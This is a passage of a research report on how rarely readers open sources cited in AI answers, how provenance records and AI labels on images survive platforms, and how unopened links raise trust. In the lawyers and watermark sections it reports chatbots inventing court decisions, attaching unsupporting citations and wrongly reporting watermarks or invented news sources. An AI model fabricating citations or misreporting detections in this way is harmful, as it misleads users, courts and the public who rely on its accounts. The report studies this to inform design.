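The opening rate implied by the 8% depends on which clicks it covers. If it covers searches that showed an overview, the rate is 0.08 × 0.37, or about three clicks per 100 overviews. If it covers all the control group's clicks, including those on pages without an overview, the rate is 0.08 × 0.53 ÷ 0.41, or about ten per 100, where 0.53 is the control group's outside clicks per search overall and 0.41 is the share of searches that produced an overview. Pew's data support the lower figure, because about one click in nine on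 pages with an overview went to a cited source, which is close to 8%.

Agarwal and Sen's rate of three per 100 is still higher than Pew's one per 100. Agarwal and Sen counted every click that followed a search, while Pew counted only the next step after each page visit. Agarwal and Sen's participants also all used desktop computers, and Wikipedia readers click references about four times as often on desktops as on phones.

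People now see many more of these answers. Overviews appeared on 18% of searches in the Pew data and 41% in the experiment ten months later. The samples differ, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. Agarwal told Seufert that Google has also started to make the links more prominent, for example with a scrollable row of links, but that he didn't yet know whether this had changed how often people click.

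People who trust AI more may be less likely to leave the page. In the April draft, on searches that produced an overview, participants who rated their trust in AI information at 4 or 5 out of 5 made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than the rest of the control group, a large difference when the average is 0.38. This is a bad sign for any safeguard that relies on readers choosing to check, because a wrong answer is most likely to convince the people who trust AI most.

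The extension sent another group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. They clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per conversation, compared with 0.53 times per search in the control group. A conversation can contain several questions, so the rate per answer is lower still. The comparison is only suggestive, because many people in this group dropped out or installed tools to get around AI Mode, and those who stayed probably liked it more than most people would.

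### Readers of the Washington Post

Rates can be much higher elsewhere. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), readers opened a cited article after about 14% of searches. The data come from an experiment that the Washington Post ran on its website with 37,561 readers from 1 October to 7 November 2024. When a reader first used the site's search box, the newspaper assigned them to see either ordinary results alone or ordinary results below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles. The table shows what readers did immediately after each search.

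| Next action | Ordinary results only | AI answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article the answer had cited | 0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the visit | 21.1% | 21.3% |

The 14.3% is a share of 24,683 searches. Of the 10,922 readers with AI answers, 2,547 (23%) opened at least one cited article during the experiment. The true share of readers is a little higher, because this count leaves out articles the researchers couldn't assign to a topic.

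A click counted as opening a cited article if an AI answer had cited that article earlier in the same visit, even if the reader clicked on it in the ordinary search results. The citations and the ordinary results came from the same archive and search system, so many articles probably appeared in both. Some of the 14.3% is therefore likely to be ordinary browsing. But the denominator also includes searches that produced no AI answer, which lowers the figure. The records contain 14,413 different answers. If each had appeared only once, readers would have opened a cited article after about 24% of answers.

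Adding the answer reduced the number of articles opened per search by 19%, but readers searched 29% more often, so each person opened slightly more articles. Agarwal and Sen found no such rise in searches on Google. Some of the extra searches at the Post may have been attempts to check an answer, but most were probably follow-up questions.

### Why 1% and 14% can both be right

When there was no AI answer, Post readers opened an article after 52.9% of searches, while Pew's panel clicked an ordinary result in 15% of Google visits. Post readers were thus about three and a half times as likely to open something. Visitors to a newspaper's website have come to read articles, whereas people on Google often want a single fact.

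That leaves a gap of about four times. Part of it arises because the Post counted clicks more loosely than Pew did. A Post reader who clicks also stays on a site they already know and chose to visit, while a Google user goes to one they may never have heard of. On a phone, the links may also be hidden at first.

For an ordinary question on Google, the best estimate is that people open a cited source one to three times in 100. The Post's figure is a better guide for AI systems inside a collection that people visit to read, such as a library or a company's document archive. Neither figure measures how often people check the answer, since readers also click for more detail. Lee and colleagues add that a reader who doesn't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

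### When people have to use the sources

In *Seeing to Think*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 Americans to write a short argumentative essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with the help of a chatbot that searched the web. Participants had to ask the chatbot at least four questions and cite at least four sources, which gave them a reason to look at the sources. They had also watched a video that showed them how to view the source details. The chatbot cited about 26 sources per session.

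Participants used one of four layouts: a collapsible list, a pop-up card, a footer under each answer or a sidebar beside the text. The figures are averages per person.

| Layout | Times the cursor rested on a citation or source card | Sources opened | Seconds spent reading sources | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 24 | 4.5 | 69 | 5.4 |
| Pop-up card | 23 | 1.2 | 23 | 5.4 |
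| Footer | 36 | 2.2 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 41 | 2.6 | 52 | 5.5 |

People cited sources that they hadn't opened. With the pop-up card they opened 1.2 sources and cited 5.4, so at least three-quarters of their citations were to pages they hadn't opened. With the sidebar, at least half of their citations were. The typical session lasted 23 minutes, and even with the collapsible list people spent only about 5% of that time reading sources. Each opening lasted seven to 12 seconds on average, long enough to read 50 words at most. These averages overstate how much a typical person read, because a few patient readers account for much of the time.

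The collapsible list got the most openings, but that doesn't make it the best layout. It hid the title, website and excerpt, so people had to click to learn anything about a source. The other layouts showed some of that information without a click, and people with the footer or the sidebar looked over many more sources without opening them. A company that compared its designs by opening rate alone would choose the one that makes readers do the most work to learn about a source.

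Some evidence suggests that the sidebar helped people think about what they saw. He and Liu had a language model grade the essays for critical thinking. As the number of citations rose, grades went up with the sidebar and stayed flat or fell with the collapsible list. With few citations, however, the sidebar essays scored worse. Footer users cited much less after the fourth answer, and He and Liu suspect that scrolling back to the sources under earlier answers was too much trouble. That is plausible, but 61% of participants stopped after the required four questions, so the later figures come from a smaller, keener group.

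The task required citations, so participants had more reason to open sources than someone asking a chatbot a casual question. But He and Liu didn't plant errors, so participants had little reason to doubt the sources, and they faced no penalty for citing a page they hadn't opened.

The 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's study did have to judge whether answers were accurate, but they also seldom opened the references. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources, and rated most of the AI systems, including some with poor references, above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. The study is small and the systems date from July 2025, but the result fits the other studies.

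### What people say they do

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 94.7% of AI users said they verified responses some of the time. The most common steps were to look for more information online, review the sources the AI had provided and see what other people had written. Few asked the chatbot how confident it was or compared several chatbots. People's main reasons for checking were to be sure for themselves (58.5%) and to be sure before telling others (52.2%), while 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important.

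Other answers suggest that people check occasionally rather than routinely. On a five-point scale, respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI responses are accurate until proven otherwise, or that they check only when something looks obviously false. Most had reason to check, since 81% had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. In interviews before the survey, one participant said that she would click on a source, but that if she were in a rush, "I would probably not want to."

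People could be choosing sensibly when to check. Someone who opens the sources for medical questions but not for recipes could still open few sources on average. The log studies don't separate medical or legal questions from the rest, so they can't show whether people do this. They also wouldn't count a new search, respondents' favourite way to check, as opening a cited source. Even so, if people reviewed the AI's sources for a tenth of their questions, the logs should show a rate several times higher than 1%.

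*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a larger Reuters Institute survey covering 27 markets, found that 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, though, so the 4% agrees with the logs only at first glance. Among people who do use chatbots for news, about 44% (4 ÷ 9) say they always or often click through. Since both figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

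If 44% of users opened a source after half of their answers, the opening rate would be at least 22%, well above the Post's 14%. Some of the gap could be real, because people who get news from chatbots are unusually keen on news. In the survey, 18% of the heaviest news consumers used them for news, compared with 7% of people who follow the news once a day. But the Reuters Institute warns that self-reports can be wrong, and exaggeration probably explains much of the gap.

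Among people who click through from chatbots, 51% say they want more detail, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media. But chatbot users are more likely than the other two groups to say they want to verify the news or find out about the source. Clicks from chatbots may therefore involve checking more often than clicks on Wikipedia references, which seem to come mostly from curiosity. However, around a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot how reliable a source is, and that check depends on the chatbot's accuracy.

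Surveys can also get the order of products wrong. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by Ipsos for a publishers' trade body. It found that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in a response, against 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. In Agarwal and Sen's logs, AI Mode did no better than overviews, with an average of 0.36 outside clicks in a whole conversation against about 0.37 in a single search with an overview. The two studies cover different countries and kinds of link, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the logs are the better guide because they record what people did.

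The British survey also found that about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search without leaving it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Habit may make people less careful, but daily users may also ask easier questions or have trusted AI more from the start.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers have much stronger reasons to check than survey respondents or paid essay writers. They have a professional duty not to mislead the court, they know how to look up a case, and a judge can punish them for a false citation. But some still don't check. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

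Since then, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI systems fabricated, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the Free Law Project. The count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The database listed 1,455 cases in May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, an increase of half in about five months, and 1,492 of those were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in late October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

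These numbers are easy to misuse. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves, without a lawyer's training or duties. The database covers only court decisions, so it misses false citations that nobody noticed. It also includes AI-generated material other than false citations, such as invented arguments. The growth may come from wider use of AI as much as from less careful checking. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates (law students on placements) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

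Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. Suppose that 700 of the cases (an invented figure) involved lawyers. Those cases would be 0.07% of the total if lawyers had filed a million documents prepared with AI, and 3.5% if they had filed 20,000. The count therefore shows that a duty to check doesn't guarantee checking, but not how often lawyers fail to check.

The individual cases are clearer evidence than the total. An invented decision is the easiest error to find, because a search for the case name in a free database of court records should show within a minute or two that it doesn't exist. When a lawyer files one, probably nobody on their side tried to open it. A real decision that doesn't support the argument is much harder to spot, because somebody has to read it. Specialised legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still gave false information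 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

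## AI-made images and video: labels with a provenance record

A lawyer who doubts a court decision can look it up by name, but someone who sees a video of a flooded city in a social media feed has nothing to look up. If an AI system made the video, there is no original recording. Technology companies, camera makers and news organisations have tried to solve this by attaching a record of a file's history to the file. Their common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects led by Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others in 2020. Its provenance records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

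### How a record gets onto a file

Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, in *Media Provenance*, an account of trials at the BBC and in Norwegian newsrooms, divide the process into four steps:

1. A camera, AI tool or editing program writes statements about the file, such as the date, the place or the use of generative AI.
2. If the file derives from earlier files, the program can add links to their records.
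3. The program calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from the file's data. If anyone changes the data, the code no longer matches.
4. The program signs all of this digitally, using a certificate that identifies the signer.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the signed bundle a *manifest*. The German broadcaster DW gives the example of a photo that accompanied an interview with the former Afghan president Hamid Karzai in Kabul. A camera that supports the standard would record and sign the photographer's name, the place and the date when the picture was taken. If an editor later changed the photo, the editing program would add a new manifest to the old one. C2PA recommends reserving new manifests for significant moments, such as creating or exporting a file, because each signature takes work.

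Few cameras can digitally sign what they record yet, and BBC's *Content Credentials* (2025) describes one of the first video cameras that can. For pictures sent in by the public, BBC journalists check the time, place and weather by hand, and the BBC signs their findings.

The record can be damaged or lost as a file is edited and shared. If someone edits the file in a program that doesn't support the standard, the record becomes *incomplete*, and if someone tampers with it, it becomes *invalid*. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels, notes that a screenshot copies the picture without the record. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the record, but right-clicking and saving the same video removed it.

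When someone uploads a file, the platform may read the record and add its own label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for such signals. What the viewer sees depends on the platform. C2PA recommends four levels of detail, from a small icon to a full technical history. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) shows how one AI-made image looked on several sites. LinkedIn automatically displayed a "Cr" icon that opened the details when selected. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting had declared the image to be AI-made.

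### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves who signed the file and what the signer declared, but not that the declaration is true. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, C2PA's only security claims are that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. The standard lets signers exclude other parts from this check, and changes there go undetected.

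C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free of tampering, but most people would take an "authentic" video to be one that shows what really happened. A camera that signs its footage would produce a valid record even if it were filming a screen playing a fake video.

The BBC launched the feature in March 2024 with an example, a video of an incident at a cemetery in Haiti that its fact-checking team, BBC Verify, had examined. The BBC later added a correction because a social media user had misleadingly mixed in some of the gunfire from an older, unrelated video. A signature on the BBC's first account would have stayed valid after the correction, since it proves only that the BBC gave that account.

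The signer's identity therefore matters. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news organisations, keeps a list of verified publishers. If a valid signature comes from someone who isn't on the list, IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool* still displays the details but adds a message about it. Genuine news can also fail validation. For example, IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* includes a story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC whose signature no longer validates because it relies on an older certificate.

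### Watermarks and public detection tools

An invisible watermark is a pattern that an AI tool hides in the pixels or sound of its output. People can't see or hear it, but software designed to detect that pattern can find it. Because the watermark is part of the image or sound itself, it can survive processing that removes a provenance record. It holds much less information than a record does. It can link an image to an AI tool, but it doesn't include an edit history or a photographer's name.

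Several companies now let anyone upload a file and look for these signals. OpenAI's page accepts images and audio and reports whether it detects a C2PA record, a watermark of Google's SynthID type, or neither, but it detects only content from OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude* is a similar tool for files from Anthropic's models, and TikTok has a preview version of one. The EBU, the European public broadcasters' association, notes TikTok's warning that no such tool is completely reliable.

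Checking an image this way takes a viewer more steps than following a link. They have to suspect the image, save it, guess which company's tool made it and upload it to the right page. If the check finds nothing, the image may be real or may come from another company's AI.

A positive result can also be unstable. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Google's chatbot Gemini to examine a picture that the White House had posted of a woman's arrest. Gemini reported a SynthID watermark, and the outlet published a story that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI. A few hours later, Google said it couldn't replicate the result. The outlet had other evidence that the picture was doctored, including an account from the woman's lawyer, who was at the scene, but an ordinary user would have had only the tool's answer.

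Many people will probably ask a chatbot instead of using the special tools. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three leading chatbots for NewsGuard, which rates news sources, using Sora videos whose visible watermark had been removed. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-made in 78% to 95% of prompts. The Decoder reports that the chatbot Grok attributed one video to a nonexistent news programme called "Sora News".

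### How often the label survives an upload

Four tests since October 2025 have measured whether platforms label AI content when someone posts it. Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran two of them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used one Sora video with a valid provenance record. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made images and videos with ten AI tools and posted 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and eight of them to YouTube.

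| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One of eight, in the video's description |
| Indicator, early 2026 | Over 200 files on five platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% of files on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
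| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%) |

Labelling seems to be improving. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in Indicator's second test and 14 of 17 files in September. A gap that large probably reflects some real progress, but the tests used different files and platforms, and Indicator found that the result also depended on the AI tool and the device used for the upload.

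In the September results, X labelled all seven files that either came from Grok, its sister company's AI model, or carried a SynthID watermark. It labelled none of the other ten, even though the files from Adobe and CapCut had valid C2PA records. X doesn't disclose its method, but this pattern suggests it relies on watermarks and makes little use of other companies' records. TikTok says it reads C2PA records, and in July it joined the coalition's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). But it labelled none of the three files from OpenAI and Runway, though each had a record.

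Labels survive much more often than the records behind them. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed the record from the video. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote a new record into the files it had labelled. On most platforms, people can't open the original record because the copy they see no longer contains it. They can open only the platform's short explanation of its label.

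These tests are also easier for platforms than real use, because the testers wanted the platforms to find the signals. Somebody who wants to deceive people can remove them. Indicator found that cropping a video, or just saving it to a laptop before uploading it, was enough to remove the data that many platforms rely on.

Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also looked at posts by other people. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for AI terms and for risky topics such as floods, war and Donald Trump, and three experts examined 500 of them. Among the 400 found through the risky topics, the experts identified 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated content that could pass for real. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 20% to 48%. The experts may also have missed the most convincing fakes, since they marked a post as generated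 only when they saw clear signs. People may take the missing label on the other 29 as a sign that they are real.

Some labels are also hard to find. All the AI labels in the sample were directly visible on TikTok and X, compared with only 82% of those on YouTube and 60% of those on Instagram. Viewers had to click once or twice to open the post's description and see the rest.

### How often people notice a label or open the record

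People do notice labels in a laboratory. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked at faces. Both AI and human labels drew an early brain response. The study also found no evidence that people could reliably tell the two kinds of face apart without a label, so the label was their only useful information about a face's origin. But a labelled post in a feed has far more competition for people's attention than a face and a label on a laboratory screen.

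People are less likely to notice a small icon in a feed. Ofcom's *User ID verification* (2025), an experiment on the badges that mark verified accounts, suggests that fewer than half of participants noticed them. Those badges identify accounts, not images, but they are about as small as a provenance icon and much more familiar. Even a reporter for The Verge who had covered provenance for three years didn't realise for weeks that every Sora video carried a provenance record.

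Nobody appears to have published how often people open provenance records on a live website or platform. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) came close in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They built an imitation Twitter feed where clicking an icon on a picture opened a panel with its history, and they logged the clicks. They used the logs mainly to confirm that the feed had loaded and that participants had used it, and their main results don't include the share of pictures whose panel people opened. That share would have been too high to reflect ordinary use anyway, because participants first saw an illustrated guide to the icon. A couple of them said they wouldn't have noticed the icon without the guide.

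The BBC's public trial doesn't provide a rate of checking either. It put an expandable panel under images and videos in some BBC Verify articles, with a link to a website that checks the signature. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* explains that the aim was to learn whether audiences would find the information valuable. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) reports that 1,200 people answered three questions about the panel. Of these, 83% said they trusted the media more after seeing it, and 96% found it useful. But these people chose to respond, and they may be a small share of those who saw the panel, because the BBC didn't report how many readers saw it closed and ignored it. The BBC's other research found a mostly neutral effect on trust.

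The same data are missing for the detection tools. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's page gives any usage figures, and nobody appears to have published how many people see an image they could check this way.

The best estimate therefore comes from similar links. Readers click a Wikipedia reference in about 0.3% of page views and open a cited source for 1% to 3% of AI Overviews. People probably click a provenance icon no more often, because they scroll through feeds quickly and often for entertainment. At a rate of 1%, people would open the record 1,600 times for a labelled deepfake with 160,000 views (the median for deepfakes in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues), and never for an unlabelled one.

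A low opening rate matters less for these labels than for links in AI answers. A label such as "AI-generated" gives the main fact without a click, whereas a link under a paragraph doesn't show whether the paragraph is right. If the platform based its label on the provenance record, software has also already checked the signature. For AI-made content, the share of people who notice the label therefore matters more than the share who open the record. The details in the record matter more for an edited photograph, because a reader needs to know what someone changed.

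### What people do with the details

Feng and colleagues tested whether provenance details improve people's judgement. The 595 American and British participants each saw nine posts, first without provenance information and then with it. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with a claim about the picture. Two of the pictures were deceptive composites of several pictures, and the provenance panel showed the originals. After participants saw the panel, average agreement with the false claims fell by 0.92 points for one composite and 0.82 for the other.

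But a faulty record did more damage to honest pictures. When the claim about a picture was true, agreement fell by 1.24 points if the record was marked invalid and by 0.45 points if it was incomplete. Participants seem to have read a problem with the record as a problem with the picture, even though they rated their understanding of the panel at 4.1 out of 5 on average. The study had no group that rated the posts twice without provenance information, so some of these changes may come from being asked again. That can't explain why honest pictures with faulty records did so much worse than the same pictures with normal ones, since different participants saw the two versions.

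This is a serious problem because provenance records break so easily. If platforms displayed every incomplete record, many of the warnings would appear on genuine photographs that someone had edited in software that doesn't support the standard. Platforms would do better to display what they can confirm and leave out warnings about missing steps, at least until most editing software supports the standard.

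In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested how much the details add when people don't have to click to see them. They showed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles with genuine pictures. Each preview had either no provenance information, the logo alone, a short summary or the full details. Compared with no information, the logo raised trust in the news outlet by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, the summary by 0.29 and the full details by 0.50. In the United States, the logo alone made no difference.

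These gains are a weak guide to the effect on a live website, where readers usually have to click to see the full details. If 3% of readers did, the average gain would be about 0.13 + 0.03 × (0.50 − 0.13), or 0.14 points, almost the same as for the logo alone. Putting the short summary under the picture would roughly double that gain without requiring a click.

The higher trust doesn't show that the details help people reject fakes, however, because every picture in the experiment was genuine. The researchers also wrote some of the details where the real ones weren't public, and used the same placeholder text about edits throughout. Participants couldn't check any of this, but still trusted the outlets more. A dishonest publisher that displayed an equally detailed panel might well gain the same trust, unless the website or browser verified the signature and told readers who had signed.

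## How a source link affects readers who do not open it

People open a cited source for only one to three of every 100 AI Overviews they see on Google. Most readers who don't open a source still see the links, and this can change what they believe. Because so few readers click, a small effect on the rest can outweigh a large effect on those who do.

### Links that support nothing

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address only when the cursor rested on it. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses were unrelated to the answer, because the researchers had taken them at random from earlier participants' questions.

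Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance.

Ding and colleagues also estimate that random citations earned 0.27 points less trust than relevant ones, but chance differences between the groups probably explain most of that gap. People who didn't hover over the citation number saw the same thing in both groups, and people hovered for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. Those few would have had to lower their ratings by nearly three points to produce a gap of 0.27 across all answers. People who hovered over a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. For readers who don't look, a citation therefore seems to add about 0.4 points of trust whether or not its source is relevant.

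Hovering over a citation revealed only an address, so it doesn't count as checking the source, but it does separate the more curious readers from the rest. Readers who hovered trusted the answers less. Some of them presumably hovered because they already had doubts, so hovering may not have caused the lower ratings. When people hovered over a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation, and they trusted the chatbot's next answers as much as before.

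The study's main weakness is its size. About 300 people gave some 3,000 ratings, but the analysis treats the ratings as independent, so the results are less certain than they look.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Participants read text that Google's AI had produced for nine searches, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Clickable links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12.

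Li and Aral also replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one in some answers. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who saw the same text without them, and everyone spent the most time on the first page. Even on that page, a bad link made no detectable difference. Trust might have fallen more if all the links in an answer had failed.

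Some of the answers were wrong before the researchers changed anything. Google's text on how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation and cited an article about fighting deflation.

### An experiment in which sources made little difference

After their survey, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to contradict these results. Each of 5,151 American AI users looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer, which was either right or wrong, explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw source icons under it, some a notice of high or low confidence, some both and some neither.

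The type of indicator explained only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in people's ratings, and trust was not significantly higher with source icons than with no indicator. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, although one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. The researchers assigned notices of high or low confidence at random, and the difference in ratings between the two notices was as large as the difference between right and wrong answers.

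The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. The differences between indicators disappeared, and trust in right and wrong answers now differed by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with less than 0.1 before. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread, so it allows comparisons between scales.)

The three experiments fit together better once their effects are on the same scale.

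| Study | What each person rated | Effect of sources on trust | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Ten answers to their own questions | +0.4 on a 10-point scale | About 0.17 |
| Li and Aral | Nine answers to set questions | +0.09 on a 7-point scale | About 0.07 |
| Warren and colleagues | One screenshot | Not significant | Unknown, but probably below 0.2 |

In the screenshot experiment, only about 520 of the 5,151 people saw source icons alone, and about 520 saw no indicator. A comparison of groups that size would usually miss an effect smaller than 0.17 standard deviations, so this result is consistent with both of the other findings. People also had nothing to click and no decision to make. The 0.07 estimate is probably the best because it comes from a large sample and a realistic page, although many of the questions in that study were about politics, on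 which people may already have firm views.

An effect of 0.07 is tiny for each reader, but because nearly every reader receives it, a link can mislead more people than it corrects. Suppose that half of 10,000 readers would believe a certain wrong answer without links, and that links shift belief as much as they shifted trust ratings. About 280 more people would then believe it. In the invented example at the start of this report, the same links corrected 34 people. The comparison is rough, and it leaves out the possibility that an AI system makes fewer mistakes when it searches for sources.

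Outside a laboratory, nobody tells readers which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed hard science and logic questions with a chatbot that had argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could be chance. People didn't learn which chatbot deserved their trust without being shown the correct answers, and opening a source is one of the few ways readers can get that feedback.

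### Why an unopened link is reassuring

Ding and colleagues start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means you stop monitoring them. On this view, a citation raises trust because it makes monitoring possible, whether or not anyone checks the source. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said more simply that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

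This inference is often sensible, because people who offer evidence usually expect that someone may check it. Suppose that 80% of a historian's claims are right. She gives a reference for 60% of her right claims but only 15% of her wrong ones, because she tends to find the mistake when she looks for a source, and because a false reference could ruin her reputation. Out of 1,000 claims, 480 right ones and 30 wrong ones then have a reference. A reader who never checks the references can still conclude that a claim with a reference is 94% likely to be right.

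Suppose an AI system is also right 80% of the time but puts links under every answer. Noticing the links doesn't change the chance that an answer is right, which is still 80%. The links would be informative only if the system attached them more often to right answers than to wrong ones.

The inference works for the historian because she knows whether the source supports her claim, can leave the reference out, and would face consequences for a false one. These conditions hold much less well for AI answers. The product's design usually determines whether links appear, the system can attach a page that doesn't support the claim without anyone at the company knowing, and one bad answer among millions does the company very little harm.

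Even a heavy penalty doesn't deter a writer who doesn't know that a citation is false. Judges could once assume that a lawyer who cited a decision had at least seen it, since inventing one took effort and risked a career, but a lawyer can now file an invented decision by accident.

Links in AI answers are still somewhat useful as a signal. If a system searches the web before it answers, a working link shows that a page on roughly the right subject exists. The pages that Google's AI Overviews cite support about eight claims in nine, so a reader who trusts a linked claim is usually trusting one that has support. But the links on unsupported claims look the same.

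### What a label does to everything without one

Readers also draw conclusions from a missing label. If a platform puts warnings on false stories, a story without a warning may seem to have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that this follows from ordinary reasoning about probability. In a simplified version of their model, fact-checkers never make mistakes, *p* is the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and *c* is the share of headlines that the reader thinks someone has checked. True headlines never get a warning, and false ones escape it with probability 1 − *c*. The reader's belief in a headline without a warning should therefore be:

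*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* at 50% and *c* at 40%, belief rises from 50% to 62.5%. The rise is larger for readers who think fact-checkers check more headlines. If the platform also marks checked true headlines as true, a headline without a label is one that nobody has checked, and belief stays at 50%.

In their first experiment, with 5,271 Americans, the researchers put a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.032, while headlines without a tag gained 0.011. Of the participants asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

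In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a large "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and one group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | – |
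| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | – |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

When both stamps were in use, people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines, roughly as the model predicts. The effect on unstamped headlines in the middle column appeared even though participants had been told in the instructions that an unstamped headline might be unchecked.

The people in these experiments were responding reasonably. In the first, half of all the headlines were true, but two-thirds of those without a tag were, so it made sense to believe untagged headlines a little more. That also raised belief in the false headlines that had no tag.

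The warnings still did more good than harm overall. In the second experiment, average willingness to share a false headline fell from 29.8% to about 21%, counting headlines with and without a warning. If the effects per headline stayed the same, warnings that covered less than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 13.7) = 32%). The true threshold is probably lower, because readers who see few warnings should draw weaker conclusions from a missing one.

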